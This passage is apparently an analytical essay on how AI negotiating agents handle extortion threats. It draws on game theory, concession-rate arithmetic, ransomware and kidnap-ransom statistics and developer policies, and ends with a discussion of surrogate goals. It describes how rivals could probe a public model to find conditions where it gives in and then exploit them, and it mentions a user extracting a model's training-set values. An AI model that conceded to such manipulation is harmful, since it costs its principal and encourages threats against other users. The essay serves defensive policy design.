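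*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* proves a theorem about games in which the simulator moves first and the other player sees that move before responding, as an agent does when it answers a threat. In such games, this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium without it. This seems at first to rule out any benefit here.

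However, the theorem requires the second player's response to be *Pareto-optimal*, which here means that no other available response would make both players better off. If the rival is bound to run the campaign after a refusal, refusing isn't Pareto-optimal, because withdrawing would make the rival $12,000 better off and the company $20,000 better off. The theorem therefore excludes refusal, which deterrence depends on, and doesn't apply to a target that refuses a committed threatener.

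If the rival would drop the matter after a refusal, both sides get zero, and refusing meets the condition because withdrawing would be worse for the company. The theorem then applies, but it rules out only improvements for both sides. Deterrence saves the company $10,000 and leaves the rival $10,000 worse off, so it isn't such an improvement. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether simulation helps the target at the threatener's expense.

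A simpler and more relevant result in the same paper is that when simulation has a cost and reveals only probabilities, every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium after simulation becomes possible. So if rivals already threaten and agents already withdraw, the availability of testing doesn't force anyone to stop.

### Giving in just rarely enough

An agent that always refuses suffers the full harm whenever someone threatens it anyway and follows through. It could instead give in at random, but rarely enough that threats leave the threatener worse off on average. The threatener then still has no reason to make the threat, and if he makes it anyway, the agent avoids some of the harm.

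The idea is easiest to see in the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose she considers $5 each fair, and he offers her $4, which would leave him $6. If she accepts slightly less than five times in six, he gets slightly less than $5 on average, which is less than an even split would have earned him. She still receives her $4 most of the time. If he offered $1, which would leave him $9, she would accept slightly less than five times in nine.

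The break-even rate for a threat is calculated the same way. In the bidding example, if the agent withdraws 16% of the time, the rival loses an average of $80 per threat. If he threatens anyway, the company loses an average of $26,800, compared with $30,000 if the agent always refuses. The saving is small because the campaign costs the rival little, so the agent can give in only rarely without making threats profitable. If the campaign cost him $100,000, the break-even rate would be about 91%. An agent that gave in 90% of the time would then cut the company's average loss to $12,000 and still make the threat unprofitable.

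But the agent needs to know the threatener's payoffs, which he has an incentive to misrepresent. If the campaign really costs the rival only $500, his break-even rate is 4.8%, and an agent that withdraws 16% of the time earns him $1,180 per threat. Any positive withdrawal rate makes threats profitable for a bluffer, who loses nothing when the agent refuses. A cautious version of the policy refuses whenever the agent knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, which may be most of the time if it receives messages from strangers.

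Repeated attempts cause another problem. Suppose the rival repeats his demand five times and runs the campaign only after the fifth refusal. If the agent makes a new random choice each time, it has about a 58% chance of giving in at some point, and the rival gains almost $5,000 on average. The agent could instead treat the whole series as one threat and make a single random choice. But then it might also ignore a legitimate new offer from someone whose circumstances have changed, because it may be unable to tell such an offer from a repeated threat.

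The choice also has to be random in a way the rival can't predict. If a model gave in 16% of the time because it always withdrew under a tight deadline, a rival who had learned this by probing would set a tight deadline. Having ordinary software draw a random number is probably safer than asking a language model to give in 16% of the time.

The most serious objection is that a threatener can also commit to a fixed policy so that targets adapt to him, just as a target does to make threateners adapt. If he has committed to threatening everyone regardless of their concession rates, the target's policy makes him lose money but doesn't stop him. Supporters of the policy reply that giving in to such people would encourage more of them to make the same commitment. This is a good reason to keep the policy, but it doesn't show that targets will usually commit first. Targets may have an advantage if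 many of them coordinate on refusing, for instance by using the same model, but threateners may have advantages of their own.

Finally, the policy applies only to threats. A landlord who says he will evict a tenant if she doesn't pay rent is giving a warning, because evicting her would be in his own interest. If she randomly refused to pay, she would lose her home. An agent that can't reliably distinguish threats from warnings would make the same mistake with its principal's money.

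### Do negotiators use what they know?

All these calculations assume that someone who learns how an agent behaves will use that knowledge well. Two 2026 experiments tested whether language models do this in ordinary bargaining, without threats, and got different results.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate repeatedly with the same opponent. In one game, a seller whose costs were 43 bargained with a buyer who could pay up to 63. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 rounds and could see the earlier rounds, their results mostly didn't improve.

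The researchers then added a procedure for using that history. Before each message, the negotiating model drafted five candidate strategies. A second model, given the earlier rounds, played the opponent, and the procedure simulated the rest of the negotiation for each candidate. The negotiating model then sent the message with the best simulated result.

To isolate the effect of simulating the opponent, it is best to compare this procedure with one in which a model simply judges which of several candidates looks best. The table shows how much each procedure improved on the unaided model, on the study's reward scale:

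| Negotiator | Judging the candidates | Simulating the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 as buyer | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as seller | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 as buyer | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3 as seller | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 as buyer | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 as seller | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Simulation came out ahead in every row, but each figure is an average over only ten runs. Given the reported margins of error, the advantage is clearest for Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as buyers. For Qwen3 as seller, nearly all the improvement came from having several candidates to choose from. In a second game, where the players exchanged resources, Llama 3.3 did worse with simulation than with judging when it moved second.

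Liu and colleagues also prove that when a negotiator uses an imperfect model of the opponent, the error in the predicted reward is at most the sum of the errors in predicting each of the opponent's turns. If the predictions are off by at most five percentage points in each of five turns, the predicted reward is off by at most 25% of its possible range. A threat that the agent answers once involves only one such prediction, so small differences between the tested model and the deployed agent would affect a threatener's estimate less than a negotiator's.

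In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B play both buyer and seller in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, they gave one side a ranked list of what the other wanted. They ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal.

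Sellers who had the buyer's list scored slightly lower on average than sellers without it (0.402 against 0.446), while the buyers they faced scored higher (0.719 against 0.650). The buyers' gain is more than three times its standard error, but the sellers' loss is less than twice its standard error and may be due to chance. Informed buyers gained only 0.016, which may also be due to chance. Neither side clearly benefited from having the list.

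The models had understood the lists, and in their written reasoning they identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers tended to concede what buyers wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required the models to name something they wanted in exchange for each concession. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and the share of negotiations between informed models that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

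The two studies' results probably differ because the models had to do different things with their knowledge. The car sellers had to turn a list of preferences into a plan over many turns, and they couldn't. Liu and colleagues' procedure did the planning for the model by simulating each option and picking the best. Using a concession map is closer to the second task, and simpler, because the threatener only needs to compare a concession rate with a break-even rate, which a person or a short program can do. The car sellers' failure is therefore little reassurance to a company whose agent has a weak cell, even if its rivals' negotiating models are no better at strategy.

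## Inferring whether one principal gave in

Suppose a rival has probed a public model and found that its concession rate is above his break-even rate. He measured that rate with instructions he made up, while the company he wants to threaten has written its own. Before anyone can say from a concession map that a particular company gave in, they have to answer three separate questions:

- Would the model concede if its principal allowed it?
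- How many principals allow it?
- Did this principal concede?

An evaluator can test whether a model's response to threats depends on its instructions by running the same threats with an instruction that permits concessions, then with one that forbids them. This doesn't require observing a real concession. But probing can't show how many companies have written the permissive instruction, or what one company's agent did last week. That takes evidence from the field, such as withdrawn bids, payments or a leaked log.

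### How one principal's permission affects the others

Suppose the model concedes to the rival's threat 90% of the time if its principal permits concessions, and 1% of the time otherwise. If a share r of principals permits them and the rival can't tell which, he faces a concession rate of

q = 0.90r + 0.01(1 − r)

At r = 5%, the rate is 5.45%, and each threat loses him $1,346 on average. The rate reaches the break-even level of 16.7% only when r is about 17.6%. So a model that nearly always gives in when allowed can still be an unprofitable target if few principals allow it.

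If 1,000 companies use the model, each additional company that permits concessions raises the rival's average gain by $10.68 per threat. When 50 companies permit them, the 51st reduces his average loss from $1,346 to $1,335, and he still stays away. The 177th turns an average loss of 32 cents into a gain of $10.36, so a rival who cares only about money now has reason to threaten all 1,000 companies. The 823 that forbid concessions lose an average of $29,800 per threat, nearly all of it from campaigns that follow a refusal. The 178th permission changes nothing, because the rival was already making threats. Additional permissions also don't affect a bluffer who can send threats for free, since he profits even at 1%.

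Real rivals have different costs, so there is no single tipping point. Suppose each of the 1,000 companies has one potential rival, the rivals' break-even rates are spread evenly between 5% and 30%, and the overall concession rate is 10%. A fifth of the rivals then make threats. If one more company permits concessions, rivals make about 3.6 more threats, which cost the companies about $100,000 in total. That company saves only about $3,600, because it has a one-in-five chance of receiving a threat and loses $17,800 less if it does. Each company gains by permitting concessions, but the cost to the group is almost 30 times the saving. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good, which people are tempted to leave to others, and refusing to permit concessions fits that description.

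All this assumes that rivals know r. If they don't, a permission hidden in a company's instructions won't change their estimate of it, but a visible concession will. Suppose a rival thinks r is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. He expects a concession rate of 16.6%, so a threat would lose him $11 on average. Then he sees a company with the same model give in. This is about five times as likely if r is 30% as if it is 5%, so he now puts the probability of 30% at 84%. He expects the next company to concede 24% of the time, which means a threat would earn him $885 on average. One company's concession has made the others worth threatening, even though their instructions haven't changed.

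If rivals can tell which companies permit concessions, they will threaten only those companies. Permission then costs the others nothing.

### What a withdrawal reveals

Now suppose that r is 5% and that a company has withdrawn its bid after the rival threatened it. Companies also withdraw for other reasons, such as a shortage of staff, and 10% would do so without any threat. The table shows what would happen on average if 20,000 companies received the threat.

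| | Permit concessions | Forbid concessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the threat | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Concede | 900 | 190 | 1,090 |
| Withdraw for other reasons | 10 | 1,881 | 1,891 |
| All withdrawals | 910 | 2,071 | 2,981 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation given a withdrawal is the number of withdrawals that fit the explanation divided by the total number of withdrawals. The probability that the company conceded is 1,090 / 2,981, or about 37%, and the probability that it had permitted concessions is 910 / 2,981, or about 31%. An observer who took every withdrawal after a threat for a concession would be wrong about 63% of the time.

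Some of the 1,090 companies would have withdrawn even without the threat. Leaving them out lowers the 37% to 33%. Someone with enough field data could find the 33% without a concession map, by comparing the withdrawal rate of threatened companies (14.9%) with that of other companies (10%).

People who see the withdrawal but don't know whether there was a threat have even weaker evidence that the bidder gave in. If one bidder in ten receives a threat, only about 5% of all withdrawals are concessions.

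Even so, the withdrawal can invite another threat. With a 31% chance that the company permits concessions, the rival can expect it to give in to his next threat about 28% of the time, which earns him $1,380 on average. A company that dropped its bid because it was short of staff has become a profitable target without giving in. If it had kept its bid, the probability that it permits concessions would have fallen from 5% to about 0.5%.

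### Repeated withdrawals, payments and logs

If the company withdraws after a second threat, the probability that it permits concessions rises to 79%, and a third withdrawal raises it to 97%. These figures assume that a company's other reasons for withdrawing are independent from one bid to the next. If the 10% are instead companies in financial trouble that withdraw from every bid, the probability stays at about 30% after the second withdrawal. An observer can check for this by measuring how often the company withdraws from bids when nobody has threatened it.

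A visible payment is much better evidence that a company gave in. Suppose the rival demands money, and only one company in 1,000 would have paid him for some other reason. A payment then has a 98% chance of being a concession, but only an 81% chance of being one the principal permitted, because the model occasionally gives in against its instructions. Proof of the payment is therefore not enough to blame the company's directors for a policy of paying.

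A leaked log can provide evidence of whether a company gave in. If the log includes the agent's instructions, a reader can check directly whether the company permitted concessions. The agent's reasoning is weaker evidence. Suppose the agent names the threat as its reason in 80% of concessions and 2% of other withdrawals. Finding such a passage would raise the probability that a withdrawal was a concession from 37% to 96%. However, a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its answer, and a threatener who wants other companies to think his threats work could forge a log.

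### When the rates from the map are wrong

If an observer tested the model only with permission to concede, and forgot that most companies don't give that permission, he would assume a 90% concession rate for every company. He would then conclude that a withdrawal after a threat was 99% likely to be a concession, when the correct probability is 37%.

Errors in the rate for companies that forbid concessions are easier to miss, and they matter because there are so many of these companies. In the next table, r stays at 5% and only that rate changes.

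| Concession rate where forbidden | Overall rate | Withdrawal was a concession | Company permitted concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 32% | 32% |
| 1% | 5.45% | 37% | 31% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 50% | 25% |
| 13.9% | 17.7% | 68% | 18% |

The last row uses the highest rate still compatible with 20 refusals in 20 probes. An evaluator with only those 20 probes therefore can't tell whether a withdrawal was probably a concession, or whether threats are worth making, since 17.7% is above the break-even rate. The last two columns show that as the model disobeys its instructions more often, it becomes more likely that the company gave in but less likely that anyone there had allowed it.

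The share of bidders who withdraw for other reasons matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 10%, the probability that a withdrawal was a concession rises from 37% to 74%. The concession map contains no information about this share.

### Ransomware payments

Human victims of extortion also tend to decide in private whether to pay, and researchers have spent years trying to find out how often they do. Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt or steal its data, and demand money. A victim whose files are already encrypted has suffered much of the harm. Cases where the gang only steals data are closer to the bidding example, because the gang threatens to publish the data later.

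The estimates cover very different groups of victims. The security company Sophos (2026) gives a rate for victims whose data the attackers encrypted. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports an estimate for victims in general from Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency payments. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, counts its own clients. Its overall rate appears in an interview in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), and its rate for data theft appears in its own *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) summarises a count by Ransomnews of victims whose decision became public.

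| Count | Victims covered | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, 2026 | Those with encrypted data | 48% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims in general | 28% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its clients | 19% |
| Coveware, same quarter | Clients who faced only data theft | 15% |
| Ransomnews, January to August 2026 | Those whose decision became public | Just under 9% |

The lowest figure is probably the least representative. Ransomnews looked at more than 9,500 incidents since 2018 and found a public decision on whether to pay in only 1,748, of which 244 were payments. Victims have more reason to hide a payment than a refusal. According to DCOD, the count contains no declared payment to the gang Qilin. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that Qilin claimed more attacks than any other gang that quarter. It is unlikely that none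 of its victims paid, so the public record presumably misses many payments.

Refusals also tend to become public because the gang carries out its threat. The train maker Stadler Rail refused a demand for $12.3 million, and the gang Everest leaked 201 GB of the company's data. When the Berlin state government refused to pay $2.3 million, the gang Rhysida published several terabytes of data.

Legal reporting duties only partly help an observer. LeMagIT's *Rançongiciel : comment les défenses progressent malgré la hausse des attaques (études)* notes that a victim that pays a gang to delete stolen data must still notify others of the breach. An observer can learn from the notice that an attack took place, but not how the victim responded to a demand. In the bidding example, learning that the company had received a threat would raise the probability from 5% to 37% that its withdrawal was a concession.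 The observer would learn much more if victims had to report payments. The observer also can't safely assume that public bodies refuse, since Sophos reports that 72% of local and state government organisations paid, the highest share of any sector.

Sometimes the criminals reveal that a victim paid. In the interview, Coveware's specialist mentions gangs that leaked their negotiation records, and a victim who had to pay eight times. Infosecurity Magazine reports that MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang to delete stolen data, and the gang then listed MIP's clients as new victims. These cases fit the calculation that a known concession makes the next threat more attractive, but they are not a random sample.

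#### Fewer payments and more attacks

Ransomware attacks have so far increased as payment rates have fallen, although they should eventually decrease if refusing to pay deters extortion. Chainalysis's estimate of the payment rate fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 62.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, while the number of attacks rose by 50% in 2025 alone. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that gangs listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, when fewer than one in four of Coveware's cases ended in payment.

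The size of the fall in the payment rate in 2025 is uncertain. TechRadar also reports that the number of payments stayed roughly flat. With 50% more attacks, a flat number of payments would have lowered the rate from 62.8% to about 42%, so some of the drop to 28% may come from changes in how Chainalysis counts. It seems more certain that the rate fell, because Coveware's separate figure also fell, from 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, to 19% in the second quarter of 2026.

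The rise in attacks doesn't refute deterrence, because the payment rate may still be well above the gangs' break-even rate. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment among Coveware's clients who paid was $1.88 million. At a payment rate of 19%, that is about $357,000 per attack, before the gang's costs. A few very large payments, mainly by law firms, raised the average, but a gang that attacks many victims can expect an occasional large payment. Similarly, in the bidding example, a fall in the concession rate from 60% to 45% wouldn't have stopped the rival.

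### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

The United States has publicly refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) found little evidence that this policy protects Americans. A terrorism database for 1970 to 2016 listed 356 kidnapped Americans, compared with 149 cases involving British citizens, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, were at the top of the list, ahead of France and Germany, which reportedly pay. Jenkins cautions that there may be more Americans and Britons in dangerous places, and that an average of eight kidnapped Americans a year is too few for firm conclusions.

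He says a policy of refusal might fail to deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may want something else, such as publicity. In Argentina in the 1970s, the government refused guerrillas' demands but companies paid, so the guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives. A rival who could tell which companies permit concessions would switch targets in the same way.

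Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, reached a more favourable conclusion about refusing concessions. They used a statistical model in which the average number of kidnappings can jump at unknown dates, and estimated how it responded to earlier concessions. Between 2001 and 2013, concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, had also found that past concessions affected later kidnappings more than any other factor they examined.

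Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained concessions in their data:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

These rates may include concessions by other governments, but the declared refusers and the reported payers were only about 13 percentage points apart after 2001. The difference in policy affects only kidnappers whose break-even rate is between 10% and 24%, since those below that range profit from taking either group's citizens and those above it profit from neither. Even within that range, it affects only kidnappers who know which group's citizens they are taking.

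New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covered at least 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. But jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than the UK, compared with 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans.

These results conflict less than they seem to. New America compared countries' kidnapping totals, which also depend on how many of each country's citizens are within reach of kidnappers. Brandt and colleagues reduced that problem by following groups of countries over time. But a war can increase both the number of kidnappings and the number that succeed, which would look like an effect of concessions. Jenkins considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing them prevents it. In the countries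 he studied, kidnappings fell mainly when the authorities destroyed the groups responsible.

### Secret concessions and secret insurance

Kidnappers and governments have made both mistakes that an observer of the bidding company could make. RAND's early researchers found that when the authorities rescued hostages, terrorists elsewhere believed the rescue was a cover for a payment. But in the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon while its public policy was to make no concessions. European governments have also denied paying. *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites a 2014 New York Times investigation that found they had helped al-Qaeda and its affiliates earn at least $125 million from kidnapping.

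Kidnap insurance, which covers ransoms, adds to the secrecy. Jenkins notes that private consultants and insurers hold most of the data on demands and payments. In a legal commentary on such insurance, Clendenin calls the US policy "toothless" while companies keep paying with their insurers' support.

*Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes*, by Fink and Pingle (2014), models a family's choice of how much ransom insurance to buy. The family should insure fully if buying insurance doesn't raise its risk of kidnapping, and only partly if it does. Buying insurance is least likely to raise that risk when kidnappers can't find out who is insured. They then have to judge by how common insurance is, so one family's policy slightly raises the risk for every family that looks similar. In the same way, a company that secretly permits its agent to concede to threats slightly raises the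 risk of threats against other users of the model.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Researchers cannot probe a government, so they have to infer from the same few cases whether it would pay, whether it permits payment and whether it paid. This helps to explain why they still disagree after decades. For a public model, an evaluator can use a few hundred queries to settle whether it would give in, and use the field evidence for the other two questions.

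A victim's past payment may also be a poor guide to what they will do next, because paying can change them. Someone who has paid once may become known for it, and may be more willing to pay again or determined never to. Coveware writes that companies need to go through extortion only once to learn how little they gain by dealing with the criminals.

A concession doesn't change a model that starts each conversation afresh, so the old map of when it concedes still applies. This no longer holds if the concession enters the agent's memory or if someone trains the model on the company's records. A company that fine-tunes its agent on past negotiations might teach it that withdrawing is the normal response to a threat.

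The people who run the company can still learn from a concession. Suppose half the companies that permit concessions forbid them after giving in once. The chance that a company concedes to another threat after a withdrawal then falls from 28% to about 15%. That is below the break-even rate, so a second threat would lose the rival $232 on average, even though the model hasn't changed. This would deter him only if he knew that companies react this way, which he couldn't learn by probing the model.

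## Choosing a policy and access rules that withstand probing

A model's developer can train it to handle threats in a certain way, and a company that uses the model can add its own instructions. The provider that hosts it can limit who tests it and how much. A good policy has to work against a rival who tests the model before deciding whether to threaten, and against one who threatens regardless.

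### Refusing every threat

The simplest policy is to train the model to refuse every threat. This deters a rival who tests first and cares only about money, as long as the model's concession rate is below his break-even rate in every cell. The developer should therefore judge the policy by the cell that would be most profitable for the rival.

In the bidding example, the break-even rate is 16.7%. A cell with exactly that rate has a 2.6% chance of showing no concessions in 20 runs. If the model has ten such cells, the chance that at least one shows no concessions is 23%. Running each cell 40 times lowers that chance to about 0.7%. Larger demands have lower break-even rates, so they need more runs. For a demand of $50,000, the evaluator needs 77 refusals in a row before the 95% upper bound falls below the break-even rate of 3.8%.

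The policy costs the company an extra $20,000 whenever a rival carries out a threat anyway. A developer may also want exceptions, for example when someone's life is in danger. But a rival who finds an exception has a reason to make a worse threat than he otherwise would. It seems safer for the agent to pass such threats to a person than to concede to them.

Training a model to refuse threats may also change how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution*, its description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, that training on quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. It worries, for instance, that a model taught always to recommend professional help might learn to care more about covering itself than about helping people. Similarly, a model trained to refuse threats might become stubborn in ordinary bargaining. An evaluator can check for this by presenting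 the model with hard bargains and warnings before and after the training.

### Conceding only with the principal's permission

The model can instead refuse by default and concede only if the principal's private instructions permit it. A rival who can't read those instructions has to guess which companies permit concessions. If only 5% do, his threats lose him money on average, as calculated earlier. Those few companies can still concede to limit their losses.

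The evaluator should test the model with permission, without it, and in two cases where the model might wrongly infer permission. In one, the company's instructions are vague, such as "never lose money". In the other, the rival's message claims that the company has approved a withdrawal. The model should refuse in both cases.

A company can also limit how much its agent can give away. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, requires agents to work within an agreed scope, which can include a maximum cost. Suppose the rival demands money and the agent can pay at most $1,000. His break-even rate is then $2,000 / $3,000, or about 67%, so threats don't pay even if the agent gives in half the time. The limit has to cover all payments together, or he could come back for another $1,000.

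### Referring every threat to a person

If the agent refers every threat to the sales director, testing the model reveals little about what the company will do. But the agent has to recognise a threat before it can refer it. Suppose it refers 90% of threats and gives in to half of the rest. It then gives in to only 5% of threats overall, but if the ones it fails to refer are all veiled, it could be giving in to as many as 50% of veiled threats. The evaluator should therefore measure the share of threats referred in each cell.

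Referral takes up people's time, especially if the agent raises false alarms. An agent that receives 1,000 harmless messages a day and flags 2% of them gives the director 20 to read. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial steps can get them used to approving everything. If the director starts doing that, the model is effectively making the decision again.

The company also needs a rule for when nobody answers before the deadline. If the agent withdraws in that case, a rival can force it to withdraw just by setting a short deadline. The evaluator can test this by sending threats outside office hours.

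### Publishing the policy or keeping it secret

A policy of refusing to give in to threats deters only rivals who know about it, so a company or developer with such a policy has good reason to publish it. Test results for a named version of the model would make the policy more believable, and outsiders could check those results with their own probes. Publishing is less attractive if the policy allows concessions under certain conditions, because rivals would learn which conditions to create.

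Outsiders can't rely on the text alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude and its constitution.

Keeping the policy secret gives the developer of a public model little protection, since anyone can measure how the model responds. The policy's text may also leak. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values, which it had learned in training, before Anthropic published it.

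A company's own instructions to its model are easier to keep private. According to Lawfare, Anthropic publishes its system prompts while other AI companies don't. Secrecy protects companies that let their models give in to threats, because outsiders can't tell them apart from companies that refuse. Companies that refuse don't benefit from secrecy and may be better off proving that they refuse.

When some companies prove that they refuse, the others look more likely to give in. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies permit concessions and the other 950 forbid them. If 716 of the 950 prove that they do, about 17.6% of the remaining 284 permit concessions, which is just enough to make all 284 worth threatening, including the 234 that would refuse.

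### Who should decide

The table shows the company's average loss under four policies against two rivals. The first rival knows how often companies like this one give in, and threatens only if he expects to gain from it. The second threatens regardless and runs his campaign after every refusal.

| Policy | Loss if the rival threatens only when it pays | Loss if he threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
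| Always concede | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Refuse (1% concession rate) | $0 | $29,800 |
| Permit concessions privately, as 5% of companies do | $0 | $12,000 |
| Refer threats to a person (13% concession rate) | $0 | $27,400 |

The 13% comes from the earlier example in which the sales director reviewed the agent's recommendations. The zero in that row is correct only if the rival knows that a person decides. If he tested only the agent, he would see it recommend withdrawing after 40% of threats and wrongly conclude that a threat was worth making.

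Private permission to give in looks best for the company only because most other companies refuse. Their refusals deter the rival, and the company can still pay $10,000 to avoid $30,000 of harm. The developer has to choose between letting each principal have this permission and holding them all to the same policy.

#### The case for obeying the principal

The company would bear the $30,000 loss, so it has a strong claim to decide whether to risk it. It also knows things the developer doesn't, such as whether it could survive the campaign. OpenAI gives a more general reason for following instructions. If it trained models to obey only when this fitted OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to respect reasonable business decisions without demanding a justification.

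A fixed policy may also be hard to enforce, because if the agent refuses to withdraw the bid, the company can withdraw it itself or switch to a model that obeys. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, discuss the argument that competition will push developers towards models that customers can adjust, and that many users will override a model's character through instructions or fine-tuning. They think developers will still have considerable freedom, particularly in rare situations that hardly affect sales. Threats are probably rare enough to qualify.

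#### The case for a fixed policy

A company that lets the model give in to threats makes it more profitable to threaten the model's other users. But even that company can benefit from a policy that binds everyone.

In the earlier example, 1,000 companies each have one potential rival, the overall concession rate is 10%, and a fifth of the rivals make threats. A company that permits concessions loses $2,400 on average, and one that forbids them loses $5,960. Because the rivals' break-even rates are all at least 5%, a fixed policy that held every company to a 1% concession rate would deter all of them, and no company would lose anything.

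This agreement ends if enough rivals threaten regardless. Suppose 20% do, and the other 80% behave as before. A company that permits concessions loses $5,960 under the fixed policy, but only $4,320 if each company can choose. The other companies still prefer the fixed policy, which cuts their average loss from $10,728 to $5,960. In this example, companies that permit concessions start to prefer free choice once about 12% of rivals threaten regardless. Probing a model can't show how many rivals would do this, so a developer would need evidence from real threats.

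#### A default that principals can override

Developers can compromise by making refusal the default and letting principals explicitly override it. OpenAI, for example, ranks its rules by how easily they can be overridden. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root rule. Companies can override a developer-level default, but only explicitly. Even hints in the context can override a guideline.

If refusal were only a guideline, a model might interpret "never lose money" as permission to concede. Requiring an explicit override would make each company choose deliberately, which would probably keep such permissions rare. The conflict would remain, because each company that overrides the default still harms the others. A root rule would prevent that, but OpenAI says it sets such rules only when it considers them necessary for the broad range of people who use its models.

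### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to take orders from outsiders. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text and tool output have no authority unless someone with authority grants it. Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in emails and documents as information. An agent that follows either rule won't withdraw just because the rival tells it to in a message.

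But a threat also gives the agent a reason to comply, and information about a $30,000 loss is relevant to its work. OpenAI says that a claim such as "if you don't do this, 1000s of people will die" shouldn't change how a model interprets higher-ranking rules. This protects an existing rule against conceding, but an agent without such a rule still has to decide whether the contract is worth $30,000 of harm.

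OpenAI's rules on scope are more useful here. They forbid an agent to go beyond what the user or company has authorised, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. If the company authorised its agent to bid but not to withdraw, the agent should ask for approval before withdrawing. OpenAI also tells models to act as though their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a test. A model that did this consistently would give the same answer to a probe as to a real threat. Because models must not pursue self-preservation, a threat to shut the model down shouldn't give it a reason to concede.

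Anthropic describes a case much like the bidding example, in which Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent representing another. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests, and can treat the agent with suspicion if it becomes adversarial.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. This could be a problem with threats, because conceding often looks best once someone has made a threat. But Anthropic also says that rules make more sense when a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation", which describes threats well. Anthropic adds in its announcement of the constitution that firm rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, though they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

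thezvi, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, points out that the constitution doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory. In this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. A model that reasoned this way would choose one answer for all its copies, which, as in the earlier example of the probe and the real threat, favours refusing.

### Redirecting threats to something harmless

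A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that threats shift to something harmless. In the bidding example, the company could have its agent treat the rival burning $2,000 of his own cash as seriously as a hostile campaign that costs him $2,000. He could then threaten to burn the money and have the same chance of making the agent withdraw. If the agent refused and he carried out the threat, he would still lose $2,000, but the company would lose nothing.

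If the agent gives in 30% of the time, a surrogate goal cuts the company's average loss per threat from $24,000 to $3,000 but leaves the rival's average gain at $1,600. It therefore doesn't deter threats, and the company still loses the contract when its agent withdraws. But as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a surrogate goal doesn't hurt the threatener, and the company doesn't have to work out how often its agent should concede.

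The rival has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both earn him the same amount. The company could make its agent slightly firmer against the ordinary threat. If the agent gave in to it 28% of the time instead of 30%, the rival would earn $1,360 from threatening a campaign and $1,600 from threatening to burn money. But a rival who ignored the surrogate goal would then face a different agent from the one the company originally wanted.

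#### How well the methods worked

Oesterheld and colleagues compared three main ways of giving a model this goal, using their 101 scenarios:

- *Prompting* explains surrogate goals to the model and gives it examples of the different kinds of threat.
- *Fine-tuning* trains the model to answer a threat to burn money as it would answer the matching ordinary threat.
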